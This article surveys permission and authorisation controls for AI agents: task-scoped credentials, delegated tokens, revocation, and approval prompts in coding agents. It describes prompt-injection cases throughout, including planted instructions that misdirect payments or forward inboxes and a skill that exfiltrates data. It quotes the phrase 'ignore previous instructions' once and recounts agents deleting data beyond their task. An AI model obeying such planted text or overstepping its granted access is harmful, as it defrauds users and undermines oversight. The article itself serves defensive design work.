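*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the two kinds of refusal. Hagverdiyev gave five small, locally run models 128 scenarios about files, calendars, mail and payments. In each scenario, the model read material containing a planted instruction and then made its next request. He recorded that request, reset the service to its earlier state, and submitted the identical request with a broad credential and with three kinds of credential limited to the task. The model had already made its choice, so any difference in the outcome came from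 the credential.

The models made 2,054 requests that fell outside their tasks. With the broad credential, 1,649 of them ran. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so stopping them should not count as a benefit of a task limit. With the limited credentials, none of the 2,054 ran, and the software did not refuse any request that the task permitted. The limited credentials did not change how often the planted instructions misled the models.

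The limits worked without error partly because Hagverdiyev supplied the list of permitted actions for every scenario himself. His experiment shows that software can enforce a correct list. Producing that list is harder, and Noyan's classifier got it wrong on about a fifth of the tasks.

When refused an action, Qwen3 4B always continued with a permitted one or stopped, while Mistral 7B did so in only about 54% of cases. Hagverdiyev did not check whether the models finished the original tasks correctly.

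Developers can also train a model to request less access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model completed 1,020 of 1,020 test episodes safely, compared with 689 before training. A strict limit would block such a model less often, but the training does not replace the limit.

### Permissions that change during a task

Both Noyan's classifier and Hagverdiyev's lists fix an agent's permissions before it starts, which works badly when the agent finds out what it needs along the way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding agent with a common type of token for GitHub, a service that stores code in repositories. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs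 two read-only tools. If its next task is to repair a failing build, it needs write access.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) changes an agent's permissions as the task proceeds. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The jobs are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. After the agent reads the email, a language model proposes rules that let it read mail and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a tighter rule that allows posts to that name only.

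Ordinary software compares each proposal with the rules in force. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, the software applies new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the language model falls for it, the proposal to allow outgoing email counts as an expansion and has to wait.

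Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, chat and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. The software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates depended largely on the language model not proposing what the attackers wanted. When a person reviewed every expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject malicious changes.

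Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions. But the system considers an update after every step, so roughly half of ten-step tasks would still trigger a request for approval.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new token for each tool call. Under its banking rules, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the recipient's name comes only from a document the agent has read, the software refuses the payment. Each refusal lowers the agent's trust score. By default, the agent loses its permission to change anything after two suspicious events and all its permissions after three.

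In the benefits office, this check would stop a payment to a stranger but not the forged rent figure, because the amount has to come from claimants' letters.

With GPT-5.4, AGENTCAP reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 33.23% to zero. Task completion under attack barely moved, from 75.68% to 75.04%, but on tasks with no attack it fell by 7.2 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent themselves, using GPT-4o for all three conditions:

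| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 81% | 73.61% | 45.63% |
| Progent | 68.04% | 59.64% | about 5% |
| AGENTCAP | 78.35% | 74.88% | 5.09% |

In this run, Progent lowered ordinary task completion by about 13 percentage points, far more than its developers had reported. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say its generated rules often allowed only the values that the language model had predicted from the task, so legitimate calls with other values failed. They also included two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues had excluded as unrealistic, which may account for some of the difference in successful attacks.

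AGENTCAP has an important advantage in this comparison because its developers wrote the rules for each area by hand, after reading the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, while Progent's language model had to produce rules for each task as the task arrived. A company with a few well-understood kinds of task could also write rules by hand. For a general assistant whose users ask for something new every day, Progent's result is probably the better guide to the drawbacks of narrow permissions. Each AGENTCAP result comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt their methods to the defence.

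### A role as the ceiling and a task as the grant

Roles are easier for people to check. An auditor could read the six lists at Noyan's company in an afternoon and ask why Engineering needs 26 points' worth of access. Task grants produce a different set of permissions for every job, so the auditor would have to review the method that generates them and a sample of the results. A forged task description doesn't change a role's permissions. When the role excludes the dangerous tool, as in Skilder's social-engineering scenario, it can be fully effective without a classifier.

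The weakness of roles is that the same action can be right for one task and wrong for the next. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. One skill records the user's work sessions and draws a chart. When a user asks to see the chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside account, along with details of the computer and its command history. A role that allows both reading files and sending messages would permit this. The study found excess behaviour of some kind in 6,590 of the 68,312 skills examined, nearly one in ten.

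They also tested a suspect action by removing it, running the task again and checking whether the user still got the result. Then they rewrote the skill so that the action ran only when a task called for it. This cut excess actions by 88.56% without the refusals that Noyan found, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded. The method takes far longer than reading a description, but it suggests that Noyan's loss of a fifth of tasks came from the quick prediction and is avoidable under task limits.

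Agents also tend to accumulate permissions during a long session. An agent using Skilder keeps the tools of its earlier roles when it adds another, so one that starts in billing and moves to a fraud case has both sets. *CreepScope* (2026) proposes testing whether an agent can still perform an action after the legitimate need for it has ended.

Several designs use a role to set the outer limit on an agent's permissions and grant permissions for each task within it. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that task rules cannot override. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a deployed system in which roles determine which tools an agent can use. Before a protected call, the software also checks the task and whether the agent still holds the assignment. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes a small permanent set of permissions, a wider range within which the agent can temporarily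 borrow more, and a limit on dangerous combinations.

Combining role and task limits answers the main objection to each, at least in principle. The role limits the damage when someone deceives the classifier, and the task grant removes most of the access that a broad role leaves open. Nobody has yet tested Noyan's combination against forged task descriptions, where the role limit should help most. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues more broadly that benchmarks measure task success and resistance to planted instructions but rarely whether a system granted the right permissions.

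Adding a second limit can only increase the number of tasks that lose something they need, as it did in Noyan's test. A company can compensate by keeping the few permissions that could cause irreversible damage out of most roles and running the classifier at a loose setting for the other permissions. By Noyan's figures, the loose setting would wrongly restrict about five fewer tasks in every hundred than the recommended one.

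Neither kind of limit covers what an agent has already read. If an agent loses access to a confidential file after using it, the contents remain in the text it is working with, and it can still send them out if a later step allows outgoing messages. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes that the software record for the whole session that the agent has seen private data, and block it from publishing anything once it has also read untrusted material. The paper illustrates this with a simulated example but does not test it on real agents.

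Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that an organisation should examine what an agent can cause through the other agents it influences, and proposes a way to map those connections. He has worked out the method for an example company but has not tried it in a real one. The benefits office would face this problem if it added a second agent to sort incoming letters and write notes in the case files. That agent would have no permission to propose payments, but the payment agent would read its notes. A forged letter could therefore affect a payment even if neither agent exceeded its role or task.

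## How authority passes from a person to an agent and is withdrawn

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, describes an invented organisation that lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, which triggers no alerts and looks normal in the audit log.

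A short list of permitted actions, like the ones Hagverdiyev wrote for his experiment, would have limited the damage. But an organisation also needs a way to pass those permissions to the agent and any agent that helps it, and a way to take them back.

### The confused deputy

The procurement agent is a confused deputy. The attacker lacks permission to approve payments, so they get the agent, which has that permission, to approve them. The payment system receives a valid request from a principal it is set up to trust, so the attacker doesn't need to break into it.

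Someone inside the organisation can also exploit the deputy. In another of the agencies' cases, an insider asks a software update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no right to delete those logs, but the agent can write to the whole file system, so it does both.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority it is using for each request. David C doubts this works for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". He recommends treating prompt injection as a misuse of authority. On this view, an agent that follows an instruction in an email is misusing the authority of the user who asked it to read the email. A filter for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" is a weak defence because an attacker can keep rewording the sentence, whereas a check on authority doesn't depend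 on the wording.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion on X that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Once the procurement agent opened a vendor's quote, it would have only the vendor's privileges, and vendors cannot approve their own payments. Taken literally, the rule would stop the agent from ever paying for anything it had read about. The organisation could avoid this by having one agent read quotes and fill in a form, and a second agent, which never sees the vendor's text, request the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a similar division into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". If the form accepts only vendors from the organisation's own register, it will block an instruction to pay a stranger, though a false price can still get through.

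### Why the log looks legitimate

Every entry in the procurement agent's log is accurate, because the agent did approve the payment with a valid credential and sufficient permissions. But the log names only the agent, not the attacker. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss the fraud, because this agent normally approves payments. Railway had the same difficulty with PocketOS, whose agent sent a request with Crane's own token.

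An auditor could still find the fraud by checking the payments against a record the agent doesn't control, such as purchase orders that employees have signed, and looking for payments without an order. This is much easier if every payment record names the order and the person who requested the payment, which requires passing that information along with the request.

### One purchase, step by step

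Suppose Maria, a buyer at the same organisation, needs twenty monitors. She opens order 7731 with a limit of $4,000. A procurement agent compares quotes and picks the vendor Halden, which charges $3,800. A sub-agent, which takes on part of the first agent's task, handles the invoice. It calls a payment server, which sends the instruction to the bank's payment interface.

An authorisation server is the program that issues tokens. Here the organisation's own server issues the first three tokens and the bank's server issues the fourth.

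| Who is acting | For whom | Where the token works | What it permits | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Herself | Purchasing system | Place and settle orders up to $5,000 | 17:00 |
| Procurement agent | Maria | Purchasing system | Read quotes and settle order 7731, up to $4,000 | 11:00 |
| Payment sub-agent | Maria, through the procurement agent | Payment server | Request one payment to Halden for order 7731, up to $4,000 | 10:20 |
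| Payment server | Maria, through both agents | Bank's payment interface | Make one payment of $3,800 to Halden's registered account | 10:16 |

Each token permits less than the one before it and expires sooner. If a new token t′ comes from an older token t, the authorisation server should issue it only when

permissions(t′) ⊆ permissions(t) and expiry(t′) ≤ expiry(t)

Progent applies the first half as its condition for changing its rules. Tom in the finance department must approve the invoice before the server issues the sub-agent's token, so Maria cannot complete the purchase alone.

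Now the attacker's tool sends the procurement agent an instruction to pay $38,000 to another company. The agent may well accept the instruction and pass the request to the sub-agent. The payment server rejects the request because the sub-agent's token covers neither the recipient nor the amount. The log records a rejected request in Maria's name, and Maria can tell the auditor that she never made it.

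The attacker can still do some harm within these limits. The compromised tool could report Halden's price as $4,000, which would cost the organisation $200. If the agents got vendors' bank details from that tool, it could also replace Halden's account number with the attacker's. The last token therefore names the account listed for Halden in a register that no agent can edit.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes what happens when an agent delegates a task without passing on its limits. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent forwards the instruction to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the original task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment, because nothing in the request shows that the user authorised only a summary.

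The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and systems to deny access to any agent not on a trusted register. They also advise that agents should delegate only with approval, "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The table shows an example of such a chain.

### What OAuth can express

Many websites use the OAuth standard to let a program act for a user without receiving the user's password. The user signs in at the authorisation server and consents. The server then issues an access token to the program, and the service that holds the user's data checks the token.

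In OAuth, a scope is a short label on the token, such as "files:read". Such labels are much coarser than the scopes in Maria's purchase. A token labelled "email.send" does not specify the recipient, the task or the number of messages. A general label for making payments would cover the attacker's $38,000 as well as Halden's $3,800. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured transaction details, which could include the recipient and the amount. Alternatively, the organisation could put only the order number in the token and have the payment server look up the rest.

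A second extension, token exchange, lets one agent pass authority to another. The procurement agent's software presents its token to the authorisation server and requests a new one for the sub-agent. The new token can identify both Maria and the sub-agent, so the payment server can check who is acting and for whom. The exchange does not automatically narrow the token's permissions, so the organisation has to configure its authorisation server to refuse any request for more than the old token allowed.

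Every exchange also requires a call to the authorisation server. Macaroons, a different kind of token, avoid this call because the holder can add restrictions, such as an earlier expiry time, without asking the issuer. The holder cannot later remove these restrictions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* mentions recent proposals to build chains of such tokens for agents, but describes the proposals as early. A chain works only if the service at the end understands every restriction added along the way.

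### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting models to tools. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, and the program that runs the agent contains an MCP client. The current version is dated 28 July 2026. In its release post, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the protocol's access rules affect many agents.

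The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. A first connection usually goes like this:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, tells the client where to find the authorisation server, and should also name the scopes it needs.
2. The user signs in through a browser and consents.
3. The client receives a token for that one server, whose address it had to include in its request.
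4. The client sends the token with every later call, and the server must check each time that the token is meant for it.

If the agent later needs an operation that the token doesn't cover, the server refuses the request and lists the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token, a process called step-up authorisation in the protocol. It requests the earlier scopes along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose access halfway through a job. The token therefore tends to gain scopes during a session, much as an agent using Skilder keeps the tools of its earlier roles, whereas the tokens in Maria's purchase get narrower at every step. The organisation could get the same effect with MCP by starting each order with a fresh, narrow authorisation.

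The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token on to another service, so Maria's payment server must get a separate token from the bank. This prevents one stolen token from working at both the payment server and the bank. But the rule doesn't require the bank's token to name Maria, so her organisation and the bank would have to agree on how to pass on her identity.

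The July version also tightened some checks. A client may now use its credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them. When a response identifies the authorisation server that sent it, the client must check that this is the server it meant to use. Otherwise an attacker who controls one authorisation server could trick the client into handing over a code or token from a legitimate one.

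Another change puts the name of the requested tool in each message's header. A company that routes its agents' traffic through a gateway can then block a tool without reading the rest of the message. A gateway that reads only the header can block all payments, but it can't block only the large ones, because the amount is in the body.

Authorisation remains optional in MCP, and its authorisation rules apply only to connections over the web. When the client and server run on the same computer and exchange messages directly, the server should take its credentials from the local environment. An agent with broad access to that computer may be able to read them. PocketOS's agent similarly found its token in an ordinary file.

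### Stopping an agent that still holds a token

Suppose an agent is paying a $500 invoice every two seconds when the security officer orders it to stop. How many more it can pay depends on how the payment server checks tokens.

One kind of token is a reference that has no meaning by itself, so the payment server checks it with the issuer at every use. A revocation therefore takes effect at the next request, but every payment has to wait for the issuer's response. If the issuer goes offline, the server has to either refuse all payments or accept tokens it cannot check, and for payments it should refuse.

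The other kind of token contains all its details and the issuer's digital signature. The payment server can verify the signature itself, which is faster and works even when the issuer is offline. But the server isn't notified when someone revokes the token, so it accepts the token until it expires. Anyone who obtains the issuer's signing key can also make new tokens that pass the check, so an exposed signing key, as at OpenAI, is worse than an exposed token.

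If a signed token lasts L seconds and the agent acts every two seconds, the agent can complete up to L ÷ 2 more actions after the order to stop. With a 60-minute token, that is up to 3,600 ÷ 2 = 1,800 actions.

| How the payment server checks the token | Most payments after the order | Most money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only, 60-minute token | 1,800 | $900,000 |
| Signature only, 5-minute token | 150 | $75,000 |
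| Asks the issuer, then reuses the answer for 30 seconds | 15 | $7,500 |
| Asks the issuer every time | 1, if already under way | $500 |

The first two rows assume the agent received its token just before the order. If the order comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half the value shown.

The figures also hold only if the issuer stops renewing the token. Clients often hold a refresh token, which they trade for a new access token when the old one expires. If the security officer revokes the access token but not the refresh token, an agent with five-minute tokens can keep its access indefinitely. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens but does not specify how long they should last.

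Tokens that expire sooner are safer but need more renewals. A five-minute token must be renewed twelve times an hour, and an agent stops working within five minutes if the issuer goes offline. A sensible compromise would be to accept signed tokens without contacting the issuer when an agent reads documents, but to check with the issuer before every payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend stricter controls, in which a central service verifies every request and agents receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them.

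Revocation can fail even with short-lived tokens if the software no longer checks them. In the agencies' customer support case, an agent received broad access after a check at start-up and then relied on the stored result. An attacker who compromised its scheduling component could use sensitive account functions, then reach other agents that handled billing and refunds. Revoking the agent's token would not have helped while the software kept using the stored result.

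Revocation is harder in a chain of agents, because the sub-agent's token doesn't automatically stop working when the security officer revokes the procurement agent's. The authorisation server has to record which token came from which, and the services have to check that record. The bank issued the last token in Maria's purchase, so her organisation would have to ask the bank to cancel it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats revocation across several steps as an open problem, and also how quickly a partner organisation learns that an earlier permission no longer holds.

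The same review recommends revoking access after events such as the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, or a detected prompt injection, without waiting for an expiry time or a complaint. Halden's payment might go through at 10:12, while the sub-agent's token lasts until 10:20. Limiting the token to one payment prevents the sub-agent from using it to make another in the remaining eight minutes. The review also recommends distinguishing suspended agents from retired ones and keeping the records of both, so that an investigator can still find out what a revoked agent did.

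### Fifty refunds of $500

Revocation works only after someone has noticed a problem. In Stettler and colleagues' experiment, Skilder's support role limited each refund to $500. With that limit alone, an agent could pay out $25,000 in fifty refunds, and the software would correctly find each one within the limit. At one refund every two seconds, this would take about 100 seconds, which is well within the life of a five-minute token and probably too fast for a person to react.

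To stop the series, the software has to keep a total. If S is the amount the agent has refunded so far today, B is the daily budget and a is the next refund, the software should allow the refund only when

a ≤ $500 and S + a ≤ B

With a budget of $2,000, the software allows four refunds and refuses the fifth, so the loss that day can't exceed $2,000, however long the token lasts.

A signed token's contents are fixed, so it can state the budget but can't keep the running total. The refund service has to store that total, and it has to check the budget and add each new refund in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the service might check both against a total of $1,500, approve both, and bring the total to $2,500.

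MCP servers need particular care here because the July version of the protocol removed sessions. A server that has to remember something between calls can give the model a handle, a short reference that the model sends back with its next request. A handle works for a shopping basket but is a poor way to track a budget, because an agent could reset its total to zero by asking for a new handle. The server should instead attach the total to the identity in the token.

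The organisation also has to decide whether to total refunds by sub-agent, by original grant or by customer. If ten sub-agents each have a budget of $2,000, together they can pay out $20,000. A single budget attached to the original grant and shared by every sub-agent is safer. A second total for each customer would catch someone who claims refunds through several unrelated agents. If budgets are tight, though, they can run out on a busy day, and honest customers then have to wait for a person to approve their refunds.

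Ordinary software can count money against a limit, but information is much harder to limit in this way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and can combine them to infer relationships that none of the four reveals alone. The software has no simple sum to compare with a limit. The review names limits on combined effects as one of the two main unresolved gaps in the field.

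### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The centre would build example systems in its laboratories from commercially available products and publish a practice guide. The systems would identify agents separately from humans, manage their authority, link them to the people they act for, and record their actions and the sources of their inputs. In the procurement case, tracking inputs could have shown that the payment request followed a message from the compromised tool, which the ordinary log left out.

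The paper mostly proposes applying existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. Another candidate is the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which companies use to create and remove accounts across many systems. It might also let them revoke an agent's identity in all of those systems. The project would begin with agents inside an organisation and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. In Maria's purchase, it would at first cover the procurement agent and the payment sub-agent, but not an agent that Halden sent to negotiate the price.

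Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation. They accepted comments until 2 April.

NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". The centre is still collecting feedback on a rolling basis and has not yet produced a draft project description. Its staff have also started a blog series. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

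Work on tokens is further along. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines with the US cyber security agency CISA on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including those that programs use to call other programs. An organisation building a chain like Maria's can use these guidelines for the individual tokens, but NIST does not yet offer a tested example of the whole chain.

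### Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. Using an agent to approve payments goes against that advice, even if its tokens are as narrow as those in Maria's purchase.

Yet in the same guidance, the agencies write that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical work. They name no systems and give no numbers, so it is hard to tell what these agents may do. An agent at a power company might control equipment or only summarise maintenance reports. Still, the agencies include the US National Security Agency and are well placed to know about such uses. Booth and colleagues' list of uses their project might cover also includes two sensitive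 ones, agents that take security actions for a company and agents that deploy software.

The agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. They want several agents to agree on such an action and a human to approve it. If the agents all run the same model, the human adds more protection than the additional agents do. The agencies also recommend giving agents little access at first, widening it gradually as evaluations support it, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. For an organisation that already depends on agents, this is more useful than the advice to keep to low-risk tasks.

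An organisation can also misjudge which tasks are low-risk. The attacker in the procurement case got in through a tool that the agencies describe as low-risk, and the danger came from the privileges of the agent that used it. An organisation could make the same mistake with an agent that drafts emails to vendors. If the agent's token also allows it to send them, an attacker who misleads it can write to every vendor in the organisation's name.

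## Asking a human before acting: approval prompts in coding agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve an agent's high-stakes actions. Coding agents ask for approval of much smaller actions, showing the developer a command and waiting for an answer before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that such prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how people respond, and both now offer a second model that can answer in the developer's place.

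### Permission modes and sandboxes

In Claude Code, users and administrators can write rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the program ask first. A permission mode covers whatever the rules leave open. Anthropic's *Permission modes* and an earlier version of the same guide, *Choose a permission mode*, describe six:

| Mode | What runs without asking | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
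| Manual | Reading files | The user |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the project folder | The user |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, but no edits | The user, who approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and editing in the project folder | A second model, the classifier |
| Don't ask | Reading and pre-approved actions | Nobody: the software denies it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody: it runs |

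Deny rules apply in every mode, including the last. A user can also type "don't push" into the conversation, and the classifier treats that as a reason to block. But the instruction can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in this mode, which uses a classifier to block certain actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and stops instructions planted in a page from reaching the classifier.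 By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the granting of new permissions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification, but the program resumes asking for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Administrators can turn auto mode off for an entire organisation, and running sessions exit it when they receive the new setting. Turning it off stops the classifier from approving actions but doesn't revoke the agent's credentials.

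Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's computer. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from writing to these transcripts by default. This block depends on a model's judgement, so an organisation that relies on the transcripts should also send copies somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a command and any program the command starts. The sandbox has three settings. One lets the agent only read, the default also lets it write and run routine commands in the project's workspace, and the last gives it full access. A separate setting determines whether Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and another determines whether those requests go to the user, which is the default, or to a second agent called Auto-review.

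Network access is off by default in the workspace sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, calls to outside apps always require approval if the app labels them destructive, a safeguard that depends on the app's developer labelling them correctly. *Running Codex safely* explains that, for its own staff, OpenAI makes the sandbox compulsory, turns Auto-review on and requires approval for unfamiliar web domains.

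Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which works alongside auto mode. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Without network limits, a misled agent could send the user's keys to a stranger. Without file limits, it could change system files and escape the sandbox.

### A test run and a deleted home directory

Suppose a coding agent tries to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer for approval unless a rule already allows the command. In auto mode, the same rule lets the tests run immediately. Without that rule, the command goes to the classifier, which has no default rule against running tests. Codex runs the tests in its sandbox without asking for approval. If the tests need to download something, the sandbox blocks the connection and the request goes to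 whoever reviews such actions (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*).

Later the agent misreads a path and tries "rm -rf ~", which deletes everything in the user's home directory. Claude Code treats this directory as critical, and no allow rule can approve its removal. Manual mode asks the developer. In a terminal session, auto mode also asks, but it denies the command if the developer doesn't answer within two minutes. After three such prompts go unanswered, it denies further commands of this kind without asking. According to the earlier version of Anthropic's guide, these deletions went to the classifier, so Anthropic has since moved the decision from a model to a person and made refusal the default.

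In Codex, most of the home directory lies outside the workspace, so the sandbox prevents a command from deleting anything there. Codex can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and either the user or Auto-review decides. With full access, nothing in the environment would stop the deletion. The default sandbox doesn't protect the project folder, because the agent has to write there.

PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a network request. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the connection, and someone would then have had to decide whether to allow it. Claude Code's auto mode now has a default rule against deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The rule fits the PocketOS deletion well, but the classifier that applies it can make mistakes.

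### How people use the prompts

Anthropic reported in its account of building auto mode that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Neither article gives the number of users or prompts counted, or the period covered, so the acceptance rate may not have actually risen.

Users also reduce the number of prompts they get. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. At some point, 62% had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same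 habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Frequent prompts can therefore leave an agent with more authority than a moderately permissive rule would have given it.

Experienced users approve more actions in advance but also interrupt more often. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions, a threshold reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

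Anthropic interprets the change as growing trust. But Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) acknowledges that some users may have changed the settings to suit preferences they already had. The two trends may also be connected, because users who approve each command can object by refusing one, but once they approve everything in advance, they have to interrupt instead. So more interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users are watching more closely.

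*SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real users' sessions, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with it. More often, they corrected it after a turn had finished. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for code, which the developer can change again, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

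Sandboxes remove many prompts without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but again gave no sample or period. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable, since Anthropic measured the fall in prompts and OpenAI measured the share of actions that needed no review.

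### Whether approval means attention

If 97% of the commands an agent proposed were harmless and useful, a developer who read every one carefully would also approve 97%. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that people will object, but a plan is easier to disagree with than a command to list files. A developer may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design.

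*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes better evidence, such as how long people take to approve, how often they edit a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted as a test. The paper argues that if approval is only a formality, the agent is in effect more autonomous than the organisation's policy states.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Given the same commands, the auto mode classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

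The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and a developer with a live database might be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier, and Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to make the classifier its default. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, although the testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest workers.

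CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. They were willing to review work, but focused on the code rather than the commands.

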